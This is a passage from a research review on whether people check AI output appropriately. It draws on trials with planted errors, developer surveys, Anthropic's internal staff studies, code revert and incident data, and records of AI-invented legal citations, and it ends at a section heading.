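Showing people where an AI is likely to be wrong may help them check the right things. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a score from three other AI models. This group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

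The benchmark figure could only have helped physicians set their overall level of trust, while the traffic lights could help them decide which cases to look at. The trial tested the two together, so it can't separate their effects. The physicians may also have come to rely on the traffic lights, which other AI models generated, so the risk of overreliance would remain.

Ordinary explanations seem to help less. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points, but there was no sign that this came from catching more errors.

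Another cue is a recent failure. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how their solutions had performed. The programmers then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, which suggests that people can adjust quite quickly when they learn that they are missing defects. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since every participant did the tasks in two rounds.

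A visible failure had a shorter effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task where the agent's code had failed its tests, but only one of 11 when a task the agent got right came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after correcting for that. If the effect is real, people were reacting to the most recent result. The agent's first attempt contained a defect in four of the six tasks throughout, so one correct result gave people little reason to check less carefully.

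#### The right amount or the right cases

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three older experiments, which gives the most direct comparison between what people did and what they should have done. In one, Bansal and colleagues had asked people to answer multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but they lost very little by doing so. Nearly all of their shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

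The participants' level of trust was almost right, but their choices were still poor. The directive share at best reflects how much people delegate, so if Claude's users resemble these participants, it could rise and fall by roughly the right amount while people kept handing over the wrong tasks unchecked. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people see where the AI is likely to fail, rather than raise or lower their trust in general.

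### When people rely too little

The same reanalysis included an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to pick out fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was considerably better at the task than they were. In almost every version of the experiment, participants would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer, so rejecting its advice was, on average, a mistake. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding human judgement.

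*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a well-known 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases each. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. So the physicians with access missed most of the improvement the model could have offered.

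Some of those physicians may have asked the model poor questions, or none at all, which is a different problem from rejecting good advice. Still, a strong model barely raised physicians' scores in this trial, and wrong recommendations lowered them in the 2025 trial in Pakistan. Both results are compatible with people being unable to tell when the AI is right.

People who rely too little on AI also attract less attention than those who rely too much. An invented citation in a court filing makes the news, while a correct AI diagnosis that a doctor ignored usually doesn't. And many experiments plant errors but give people little chance to show excessive doubt. If half of an assistant's answers are wrong, someone who habitually doubts AI will appear to have good judgment.

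### From the laboratory to everyday use

A common objection to all these experiments is that little is at stake. Missing a defect in a practice function harms nobody, and someone who would never prescribe a drug on a chatbot's word may still copy its answer to a puzzle. Shaw and Nave's results support this objection, since modest rewards with feedback doubled the rate at which participants rejected wrong answers. People at work probably catch more errors when mistakes have serious consequences. But the experiments may also overstate how often people catch errors, because participants know they are being observed and have nothing else to do, while people at work may be short of time.

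Researchers also plant errors far more often than most AI makes them in real use, which makes overreliance look more harmful than it usually is. If the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment had been wrong 5% of the time instead of half the time, and people had behaved the same way, their average score would have been about 69%, compared with 46% for people working alone and 95% for someone who copied every answer. They would have lost much more by not using the chatbot than by following its wrong answers, so the behaviour that Shaw and Nave call surrender would have looked like underreliance.

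Errors can also be harder to catch when they are rare. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with 44% of errors and 10% of correct ratings. At those rates, if 5% of 1,000 ratings were wrong, they would catch 22 of the 50 errors and object to 95 correct ratings. Fewer than one in five of their objections would be justified, and most people would probably object less after a few weeks of this. They would then catch fewer than 44% of errors, so an experiment with frequent errors may overstate how vigilant people are in daily use.

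Results also depend heavily on which errors researchers choose. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the task, so a different choice of tasks could have produced almost any average in that range even if people checked just as carefully. Planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones because they are odder, but they can also be unusually well hidden. The wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles were the ones people tend to think of by themselves, which makes them very hard to notice.

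Participants may also have had good reason to believe the AI. People can reasonably assume that a university or hospital has vetted the tools it gives them, and the mammogram study encouraged that belief with ten correct suggestions in a row. People who use chatbots at home will have seen them get simple puzzles right many times. These expectations are well founded until the experimenter secretly makes them false. The objection is weaker against Dissanayake and colleagues, who told participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code, and against the trial in Pakistan, where the physicians had trained in evaluating AI output.

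These experiments can't establish what happened between late 2024 and November 2025, because each measures how people behave with a particular tool and a particular set of errors at one time. No one in this literature gave the same test to comparable groups of Claude users in late 2024, August 2025 and November 2025. Without that comparison, a catch rate of 39% in 2026 might be down from 60% two years earlier or up from 20%. The two trials with planted errors in physicians' cases can't show whether physicians have become more or less careful either, because the later one used a newer model and tested a remedy.

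The experiments also studied different people. Programmers in a laboratory and physicians in Pakistan may check AI output more or less than the average Claude.ai user, and the average user may have changed as new people signed up. Experiments can still show that a mechanism exists. Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, for example, makes it plausible that some people will put in too little effort when a model improves. But the size of that effect among millions of users depends on how many of them were in a similar position, which laboratory experiments can't measure.

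In most experiments, researchers also choose which tasks the AI will do. The directive share depends on which tasks people choose to hand over, and choosing well is a large part of calibration. A programmer who missed a defect in one of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks may know not to give that kind of function to an agent at work.

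## Surveys and interviews: what people say about trust and checking

Researchers can also ask people why they hand over a task and whether they check the result elsewhere. Among software developers, stated trust in AI fell, at least until mid-2025. If people delegated more because they had come to trust AI too much, their stated trust should have risen.

### Developers used AI more and trusted it less

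Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June, about two months before directive use on Claude.ai peaked, and drew 49,009 responses from 166 countries, according to ADTmag (2026). The Decoder reports that 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code, down from 43% a year earlier. The share with a positive view of AI tools fell from over 70% to 60%, but the share who used them rose from 62% to 79%, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

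Sceptical newcomers could lower the average without anyone changing their mind, but there were probably too few to explain the whole fall. Suppose only AI users answered the trust question, and the 62 in every 100 developers who already used AI still trusted it at the old rate of 43%. Even if none of the 17 newcomers trusted it, the average would have been 34%. So either some existing users became less trusting or a different mix of developers answered in 2025.

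The 2026 survey seems to reverse the trend. Stack Overflow (2026) says that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, a "huge increase" from 31% a year before (slightly below The Decoder's figure for the same year). But the 2025 figure counted people who trusted AI's accuracy in general, while most of the answers on offer in 2026 came with conditions. The 14,304 people who answered chose as follows:

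| How far respondents trust AI output at work, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Someone who trusts AI only with low-risk tasks might well have said in 2025 that they didn't trust its accuracy. Counting only the people who trust it for many tasks gives 23%, which would be a further fall. It is therefore unclear from the two surveys whether trust rose or fell that year. The share with a favourable view barely changed, at 62%.

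The 2026 answers are more useful as a description of how developers think about trust. About 80% said their trust depends on either how easy the output is to verify or how much is at risk, which are two of the main quantities in the checking rule. Their reported uses of AI fit this fairly well. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% use AI to generate code in areas they know and 61% use it to debug, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake can reach customers at once.

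However, the most popular answer is about output that people *can* verify. A developer may hand over a task because the result would be easy to test, and then never test it. Stack Overflow did ask about one actual habit, and about 16% of respondents said they visit the site more often than before to check where an AI answer came from. That share was lower than in 2025, which may mean that developers check less or that they now check elsewhere. Nearly all of them (93%) want AI tools to cite sources, but that doesn't show how often they open the sources.

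### Heavy use without trust

People whose trust is calibrated can use AI heavily and still distrust it. Suppose a developer needs an hour to write a function by hand. Asking an AI for it takes five minutes, and checking the result takes 15. In the 30% of cases where the AI gets it wrong, the developer notices and writes the function by hand. The average is 38 minutes, so the developer is right to use the AI all day without trusting it. Trust may also fall as use rises because people run into more errors and learn where the AI fails.

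If the same developer skips the check, the function takes five minutes instead of 38, but 30% of the functions are wrong. Skipping the check saves time overall only if an undetected error takes less than 110 minutes, on average, to fix later. A developer with a deadline may skip it even when errors take far longer than that to fix, and still sincerely tell a survey that AI can't be trusted. On the overreliance reading, then, distrust has little effect on what people do. Telling such people how often the AI is wrong wouldn't help much, because they already know.

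A survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, provides some evidence of this gap between opinion and behaviour (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). More than half of people were unwilling to trust AI (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), yet 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy (TechInformed). The first figure covers the general public and the second covers people at work, so the people who distrust AI may partly be different from those who don't check its output.

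The item's wording makes the 66% hard to use as a measure of carelessness, though it has attracted attention as one. In the Australian results, University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) give the item as "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy", and 57% of employees said they had. Read literally, this includes someone who did so once, on a trivial task. Someone who had never skipped a check would probably be checking too much. It is more worrying that 59% of the Australian employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. But even sensible checking lets some errors through, and people can report only the mistakes they know about.

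Gillespie and colleagues ran the survey between November 2024 and January 2025, almost exactly when Anthropic took its first sample. Unchecked reliance was therefore already common when the directive share was at its lowest. Only a repeat of the same question in late 2025 could show whether unchecked reliance grew over the following months.

### How Anthropic's engineers choose what to delegate

In August 2025, the peak month, Anthropic (2025) surveyed an unusual group, 132 of its own engineers and researchers, and interviewed 53 of them. They estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no verification, and others that it needs only a light look. Either way, they evidently supervised much of what they did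 with Claude, and they said they checked its output most carefully on complex or high-stakes tasks.

The engineers said they liked to hand over work that is much quicker to check than to do. They also gave Claude throwaway code and self-contained parts of larger projects, but mostly kept the design decisions. People who followed the checking rule would choose similarly, since they would look for tasks that are easy to check or where errors do little harm.

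Two of their other criteria fit the rule less well. One is boredom. On average, 44% of the work they did with Claude was work they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. Dull tasks are no safer to leave unchecked than interesting ones, and someone who found a task too dull to do may not read the result closely.

The other is unfamiliarity. Some engineers give Claude tasks they know little about if the tasks seem simple, but judging whether an unfamiliar task is simple takes some of the knowledge they lack. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior colleague. A less experienced user might have accepted it. Other engineers avoid this problem by using Claude only where they fully understand what it is doing.

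Many participants described handing over harder tasks over time. One compared this to Google Maps, which they first used only on unfamiliar routes and now follow even on their daily commute, trusting that it has compared every option. Drivers soon notice if a route takes them to the wrong town, but they seldom learn that another road would have been quicker. Similarly, an engineer will notice code that crashes but may never notice code that gives slightly wrong results, so a long record of apparent success is better evidence that the code runs than that its results are correct.

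Anthropic compared the answers with 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. On average, the longest run of actions without human input in each transcript rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the tasks had become harder. Anthropic concluded that Claude needed less oversight, but the transcripts show only that people gave it less.

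The answers may be a little too favourable, because they weren't anonymous, the respondents work for the company that makes Claude, and the interviewees were the first 53 people who responded. Still, the engineers were fairly open about the risks. Several worried about losing the coding skills they need to supervise Claude, much as Bainbridge expected plant operators to lose theirs. Some occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay in practice.

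### Who does the checking at other companies

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Some interviewees described checking that had moved to someone else. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the interviews, describes a habit called "Claude grenades". A few heavy users would send the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions, or have Claude write to the whole company. Sending such a message takes seconds, but the recipient may need more than ten minutes to work out what it means. One exasperated colleague announced that they would not read AI emails.

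In the theory of checking, other people may bear part of the loss from an error. Here they also have to look for it, which gives the sender even less reason to check first. A survey of senders alone would miss this, because a sender whose colleague catches the errors could truthfully say that they rarely cause trouble.

At one company, the chief investment officer knew enough to notice that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. Elsewhere, people used Claude to build things they couldn't inspect. Quality inspectors at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, made a program to monitor filtration rates. According to Huxiu, some of these new programmers found out they were using Python only when Claude told them. They can check whether the readings look plausible, but they can't check the code.

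At one law firm, AI now drafts some of the documents that junior lawyers used to write. Junior and senior lawyers review these drafts together, partly so that the juniors develop the judgement they would once have gained by drafting. This takes longer than leaving the review to the senior lawyer, but it trains the people who will have to check the drafts later. The 66 interviews are too few to show how common any of these practices is.

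### People who delegate more rate AI more highly

In April 2026 Anthropic launched the survey that its June report draws on. Anthropic linked the answers to usage records, which makes them easier to compare with behaviour. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person across Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code from mid-May to early June, and left out anyone with fewer than five sessions. About 9,700 people remained, about 30% of them in computing and mathematical jobs.

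Anthropic asked people what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. People with higher automation shares tended to give higher answers. Anthropic allows that the cause could run in either direction. People who hand over whole tasks may see what AI can finish alone, or people who already believe AI can do their work may be more willing to hand it over.

People with well-calibrated trust could both delegate more to AI and think better of it. But people who seldom check AI's work will also notice fewer errors, which could lead them to do the same, and the link would look the same in the data. It could even arise if everyone judged AI correctly, because people with simpler tasks can delegate more of their work and would be right to say that AI can do more of it.

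By contrast, people with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of tasks AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. Anthropic suspects that the experienced group's work depends more on judgement and context that AI lacks. They may also be better at spotting problems in its output.

People who delegated more to AI were also more optimistic about its effects over the next year on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job, and on meaning, autonomy and human contact at work. This could just be enthusiasm, since people who like AI may expect good things from it and also give it more to do. Controlling for how long people had used Claude.ai made little difference, but that is a rough measure of enthusiasm because some people sign up early when their employer tells them to.

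Respondents' answers about learning and skills bear on Bainbridge's worry that people lose the skills they need for checking. Overall, 68% said they learn more with AI, and the share was about the same among heavy and light delegators. 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable, and this share rose with automation. Anthropic found no sign that heavy delegators were giving up learning, but it warned that these are self-assessments and that skills can erode even while people report learning more and the skills become more valuable. Respondents may also have had different kinds of learning in mind, since a programmer, for example, can learn a lot about directing Claude while getting worse at reading the code it writes.

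### Misjudging one's own speed

A trial by METR gives some reason for caution about such self-assessments. Sixteen experienced open-source developers brought 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The trial ran from February to June 2025, while the directive share on Claude.ai was climbing. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, according to a later update on the research (METR, 2026). Yet the developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points, which means they believed it had made them roughly 20% faster.

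These developers misjudged something they had experienced directly. People have much less evidence when they estimate how many errors they miss, because they didn't notice those errors. They can probably remember more accurately whether they usually run the tests, so their answers about habits may be more reliable than their answers about results.

Overestimating how much time AI saves could also cause overreliance by itself. Someone who knows exactly how often AI is wrong, but thinks it saves twice as much time as it does, will still delegate tasks they should do themselves.

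The developers' belief that AI sped them up may have since become accurate, though. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

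METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time.

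One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. If that estimate was right, refusing to work without AI was sensible and is not evidence of poor checking. But developers in the first trial got this kind of estimate wrong, and METR published no new comparison to show whether their estimates had improved.

In a separate survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed but had increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work that METR could see, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Most of the people METR emailed never replied, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

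METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the first trial. If so, people can correct their self-assessments once they learn how inaccurate these tend to be, much as programmers in the coding experiment fixed more silent defects after seeing how they had done. METR also asked respondents how they review the AI's work, but had not analysed the answers when it published the survey in May.

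## Records of errors and corrections after the work is handed over

People can't report errors they never noticed, but others sometimes find those errors later. For example, a colleague undoes a change to a program, or a judge looks up a cited case and finds that it doesn't exist. If people delegate sensibly, the harm from these errors should be no greater than the benefit of the time saved by checking less.

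The number of errors that slip through depends on how often the AI is wrong, how much of its work people check and how many errors those checks catch. If the AI errs in 7% of tasks and people check everything but catch only 80% of the errors, 14 errors per 1,000 tasks slip through. The same number do if the AI errs in 1.4% of tasks and nobody checks. Both choices are sensible in the earlier example, where a check costs $8, an error costs $200 and checking pays off when the error rate is above 5%.

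In that example, letting through more than 50 errors per 1,000 tasks would still suggest overreliance, because someone who follows the checking rule lets through no more than that unless the AI is wrong more than a quarter of the time. To apply this test, researchers need to know how many tasks people delegated, how many errors they missed and how much harm those errors did. Most records include some of the errors and nothing else.

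### Anthropic's study of its own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) uses unusually good data, because the company's records show which code an agent wrote and what happened to it afterwards. According to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the study makes two comparisons.

In one comparison, Wilmers and colleagues measured the output of 192 engineers who had adopted agents and 74 who hadn't. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. They followed the same people over time and adjusted for company-wide changes in each month. Engineers added much more code after they adopted agents.

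The other comparison measured quality by matching agent-written code with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and directory. Wilmers and colleagues looked at how much of each kind of code people deleted within 90 days, how much they deleted to fix bugs, and how often they explicitly reverted a change. They found no difference in deletion or reverts between the two.

This favours calibrated trust. If engineers had been accepting a lot of poor work from agents, they or their colleagues should have removed more of it. But engineers decide which tasks in a directory go to an agent. If they hand over routine tasks and keep difficult ones, agent-written code should need fewer deletions, and an equal rate would be slightly worse than expected.

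Somebody also has to notice a fault before deleting the code. Park reports that commits per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level, so each commit probably gets less human attention than it used to, and fewer people may be reading the code closely enough to notice its faults.

Wilmers and colleagues, quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), warned that "tool adoption is not random". An engineer who starts a new project may adopt agents and write a lot of new code in the same month, in which case the first comparison would overstate the agents' effect. The quality comparison has less of this problem because it compares code by the same person in the same month.

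The study also estimated how long it would take employees to read everything their agents produce. For non-technical staff, the answer was half the work week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department:

| Department | Hours needed to read a week of agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
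| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

These figures assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Engineers who did nothing else for 40 hours would get through about 9% of the text, and reading all of it would take longer than the 168 hours in a week.

Engineers can still check output they haven't read in full, for example by running the tests and reading only the final version. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the share of staff's Claude sessions devoted to managing agents, which includes building monitoring dashboards and reviewing plans, rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein mentions one agent that reviews another's output. The reading-time estimate doesn't show whether such reviews catch as many errors as a person would.

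Anthropic's employees are also far from typical. By August 2026, their agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and the company had tripled in size within a year. A firm with weaker tests and less knowledge of Claude's faults could delegate just as much and get worse results.

### Reverts in public projects

Outside researchers have studied the same question with public code. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, a period that covers most of the rise in directive use on Claude.ai. The merge rates below come from dividing his counts:

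| Who wrote the pull request | Share that projects merged | Revert rate within 90 days of merging |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Humans | 76% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |

Only Codex and Devin have revert rates that differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain. The others, including Claude Code with just 267 merged pull requests, have about the same rate as people.

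Codex had the highest merge rate and the lowest revert rate. If careless reviewing caused most reverts, projects should have reverted the most work from the agents whose pull requests they accepted most readily. The differences in revert rates therefore seem to come more from the quality of the agents' work, or from the tasks people gave them, than from how strictly people reviewed that work. With only five agents, this is suggestive at best.

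Kraishan offers two explanations for why agent code held up reasonably well. Agents may write conservative code, or people may give them limited, well-specified tasks. The second would be a form of calibration. For each pull request, he searched the history of the file it had changed most for commits whose message indicated a revert. Some of those commits may have undone somebody else's change, and the search misses faulty code that people rewrote without mentioning a revert.

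Other studies of merged code mostly agree. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from humans. The agents' code introduced bugs about as often as the humans' or less often, and most differences were not statistically significant. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that people changed agent-written lines somewhat later than human-written ones, at about 83% of the human rate when each pull request counted equally. All of these studies use the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, so they don't independently confirm each other.

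A line of code can go unchanged because it is correct or because nobody has looked at it since. Estimates of how long code lasts also depend on the method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same code in 88 ways. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. For Devin, which works more autonomously, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that people changed its code sooner than human code. That number fell to three when the researchers accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together.

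Rahman and colleagues also discuss a study by Xia and Miller, who found that people changed agent code about as often as human code but made about 49% more corrections to the agent code. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the result depended on how they decided which changes were corrections. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgement, while language models agreed with it about as well as two people agree with each other.

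Reviewers also catch many errors before merging, and revert rates don't count these. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had rejected 46% of the agents' bug fixes it examined. Maintainers therefore weren't accepting whatever they received, though the figure isn't the agents' error rate, because some of the rejected fixes were irrelevant or failed an automated check.

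### Warnings, slow code and incidents

Automated scanners can find problems that nobody has noticed. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) describes a study of open-source projects that adopted coding agents, in which scanner warnings rose by roughly 18% and code complexity by 39%. Together with normal revert rates, this could mean that people now overlook more flaws, or that most of the additional flaws are too minor to justify undoing a change. Scanners flag untidy code as well as dangerous code.

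*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.52 million code changes at a large technology company between April 2025 and April 2026. The researchers, who work at Google, found that AI-generated C++ code took more effort to review and increased the use of computing resources by 5–8%. Records of reverts would probably miss this extra resource use, because code that gives the right answer but runs more slowly or uses more memory gives nobody an obvious reason to complain. The waste probably matters for a product with billions of users, though it may not for a small website.

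The most worrying figures come from Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. Faros sells analytics to software companies, and its 2026 data associates AI use with these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Size of pull requests | +51.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Median time in review | +441% |

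Developers produced more code as well as more bugs. Dividing the bug figure by the growth in pull requests gives about 33% more bugs per pull request. Dividing again by the growth in pull request size gives about 12% fewer bugs per line. These estimates are rough, because averages and medians don't divide neatly. The same data can therefore show AI making code worse or slightly better, depending on whether bugs are measured per pull request or per line.

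Incidents more than tripled per pull request and, by the same rough method, more than doubled per line. This increase is harder to explain away because an incident is a failure in a live system, which people usually notice whether or not they reviewed the code carefully. It suggests that more of the harmful errors are getting through, though companies that adopt AI heavily may also be releasing riskier products.

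Review time may have jumped because reviewers are reading more carefully, or because pull requests are waiting in a longer queue. The second seems likelier, with work piling up faster than people can review it, and that gives reviewers a reason to hurry. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports a milder version of the same pattern from DORA, a research programme on software delivery. AI increased the amount of software that teams delivered, but often made it less stable.

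### Invented citations in court

Courts provide a public record of one kind of error. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in cases where someone relied on material that an AI had invented, usually citations of nonexistent cases. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that this had happened, so an opponent's accusation is not enough.

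| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per month since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of May 2025 | 129 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | about 83 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 | about 160 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | about 155 |

The first two counts come from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The latest count is from Vaquill (2026), a legal-technology vendor, which also reports that 1,492 of the cases were in the United States.

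The monthly average roughly doubled between 2025 and early 2026 and then levelled off. The underlying behaviour may have changed earlier, because a ruling can come months after the filing and Charlotin may add it to the database later still. The database also relies on public contributions, so some of its early growth probably came from more people hearing about it.

It is tempting to take the total as evidence that people have become more careless. But the number of cases can rise while people become more careful, as these invented figures show:

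| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 0.5% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of those that courts detect | 20% | 40% |
| Cases added to the database | 200 | 800 |

The database would record four times as many cases in the second year, even though the share of AI-assisted filings with an invented citation had fallen by three quarters. The real number of AI-assisted filings is unknown, because most people who use AI for a filing and check it properly have no reason to tell the court.

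Of the 50 latest decisions in Charlotin's early May list, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. Someone without a lawyer may not know how to look up a case, or that an AI can invent one. Lawyers have less of an excuse. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses on AI.

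In one case from the list, *Payne v. State*, more than one legal professional missed the errors. An AI tool had invented two precedents and misrepresented two others. Charlotin names both the prosecutor and the judge as AI users. On 5 May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated the trial court's order and sent the case back. The sanctions included a six-month suspension from appearing before the Supreme Court and 12 hours of legal training.

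Two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors would together miss only 4%. But if each reviewer assumes that the other has checked the work, the second check may add very little. An organisation with several layers of review can therefore catch fewer errors than its procedures suggest.

### How often the AI is wrong

Not checking an AI's work is overreliance only if the AI errs often enough, and the available error rates for legal work are getting old. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of questions about US federal court cases and Llama 2 on 88%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which specialised research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering still hallucinated 17–33% of the time.

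Newer models are presumably better, but these studies can't show by how much. The error rate also depends heavily on the task. To build a test set, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gave language models little more than a case's citation and year and asked for its main holding. It could confirm only 42 of 300 answers as free of hallucination. A lawyer who uploads the full judgment and asks for a summary should get far fewer hallucinations.

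Even a much lower error rate could justify checking a brief. Suppose looking up every citation takes an hour of a lawyer's time, at $300, and finds all the invented ones. In one of Charlotin's cases from April 2026, an Oregon appeals court struck a lawyer's brief and imposed $8,044 in costs. If an invented citation always led to a loss of that size, checking would save money on average if more than 3.7% of briefs contained one. If courts noticed invented citations only half the time, the break-even rate would be about 7.5%.

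The 17–33% figure isn't directly comparable because it is for individual answers and includes errors other than invented cases. But a brief usually relies on several answers, and the risk for lawyers who filed AI research unchecked in 2025 was probably well above break-even. This is some of the clearer evidence of overreliance in the records, at least for the lawyers who appear in them.

People who represent themselves face a different risk because many of them receive only a warning. Much of the burden of their errors falls on others. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a January ruling in which the New York judge Linda Kevins complained that such errors waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money.

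### Errors in published work

Invented sources also turn up in finished work that other people rely on. On 22 April 2026, the Québec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award (a binding decision by a private judge) because the arbitrator had relied on four cases and one scholarly work that did not exist. The parties had already gone through a whole proceeding to get the decision, so a loss like this can be much larger than a fine.

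In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked every paper from three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025 for invented references. Nearly 300 papers had at least one. Most of these were from 2025, and half were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences.

The court database relies on people complaining, but Sakai and colleagues searched all the papers, so growing public attention can't explain the increase they found. However, they couldn't tell how many authors had used AI to prepare their references. If that number grew faster than the number of faulty papers, the error rate per AI-assisted paper would have fallen.

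The authors were also experts in language technology, and many must have known that language models invent references. Looking up a title takes about a minute. Perhaps they thought a wrong reference would do little harm, which is often true of one citation among fifty. A wrong reference does more harm if it leads readers to doubt the rest of the paper, and Sakai and colleagues worry that such references also harm the credibility of the conferences.

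### Errors that nobody finds

These records omit the errors that people never detect, and careless people may detect fewer errors. Suppose two teams each delegate 1,000 changes to an AI that errs in 7% of them. The careful team catches 56 of the 70 errors before release and later finds half of the other 14, so it records seven. The careless team catches 14 before release and misses 56. If it later finds one in ten of those, it records about six, slightly fewer than the careful team, although it released four times as many errors.

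Invented citations are unusually easy to prove, because anyone can look up the case and find that it doesn't exist. If the AI subtly misdescribes a real case, the opponent and the judge are much more likely to miss the error, even though it may do more damage to the argument.

Better detection can also look like worse behaviour. If courts start running every filing through a citation checker, Charlotin's count could jump even as lawyers become more careful. And if maintainers become too busy to review old code, reverts could fall while the number of bugs grows.

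Ordinary chatbot users leave the fewest records. Someone who follows wrong advice from Claude about a tax deduction may overpay for years without finding out, and even if they find out, they have nowhere to report it.

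## Data that would tell the two readings apart

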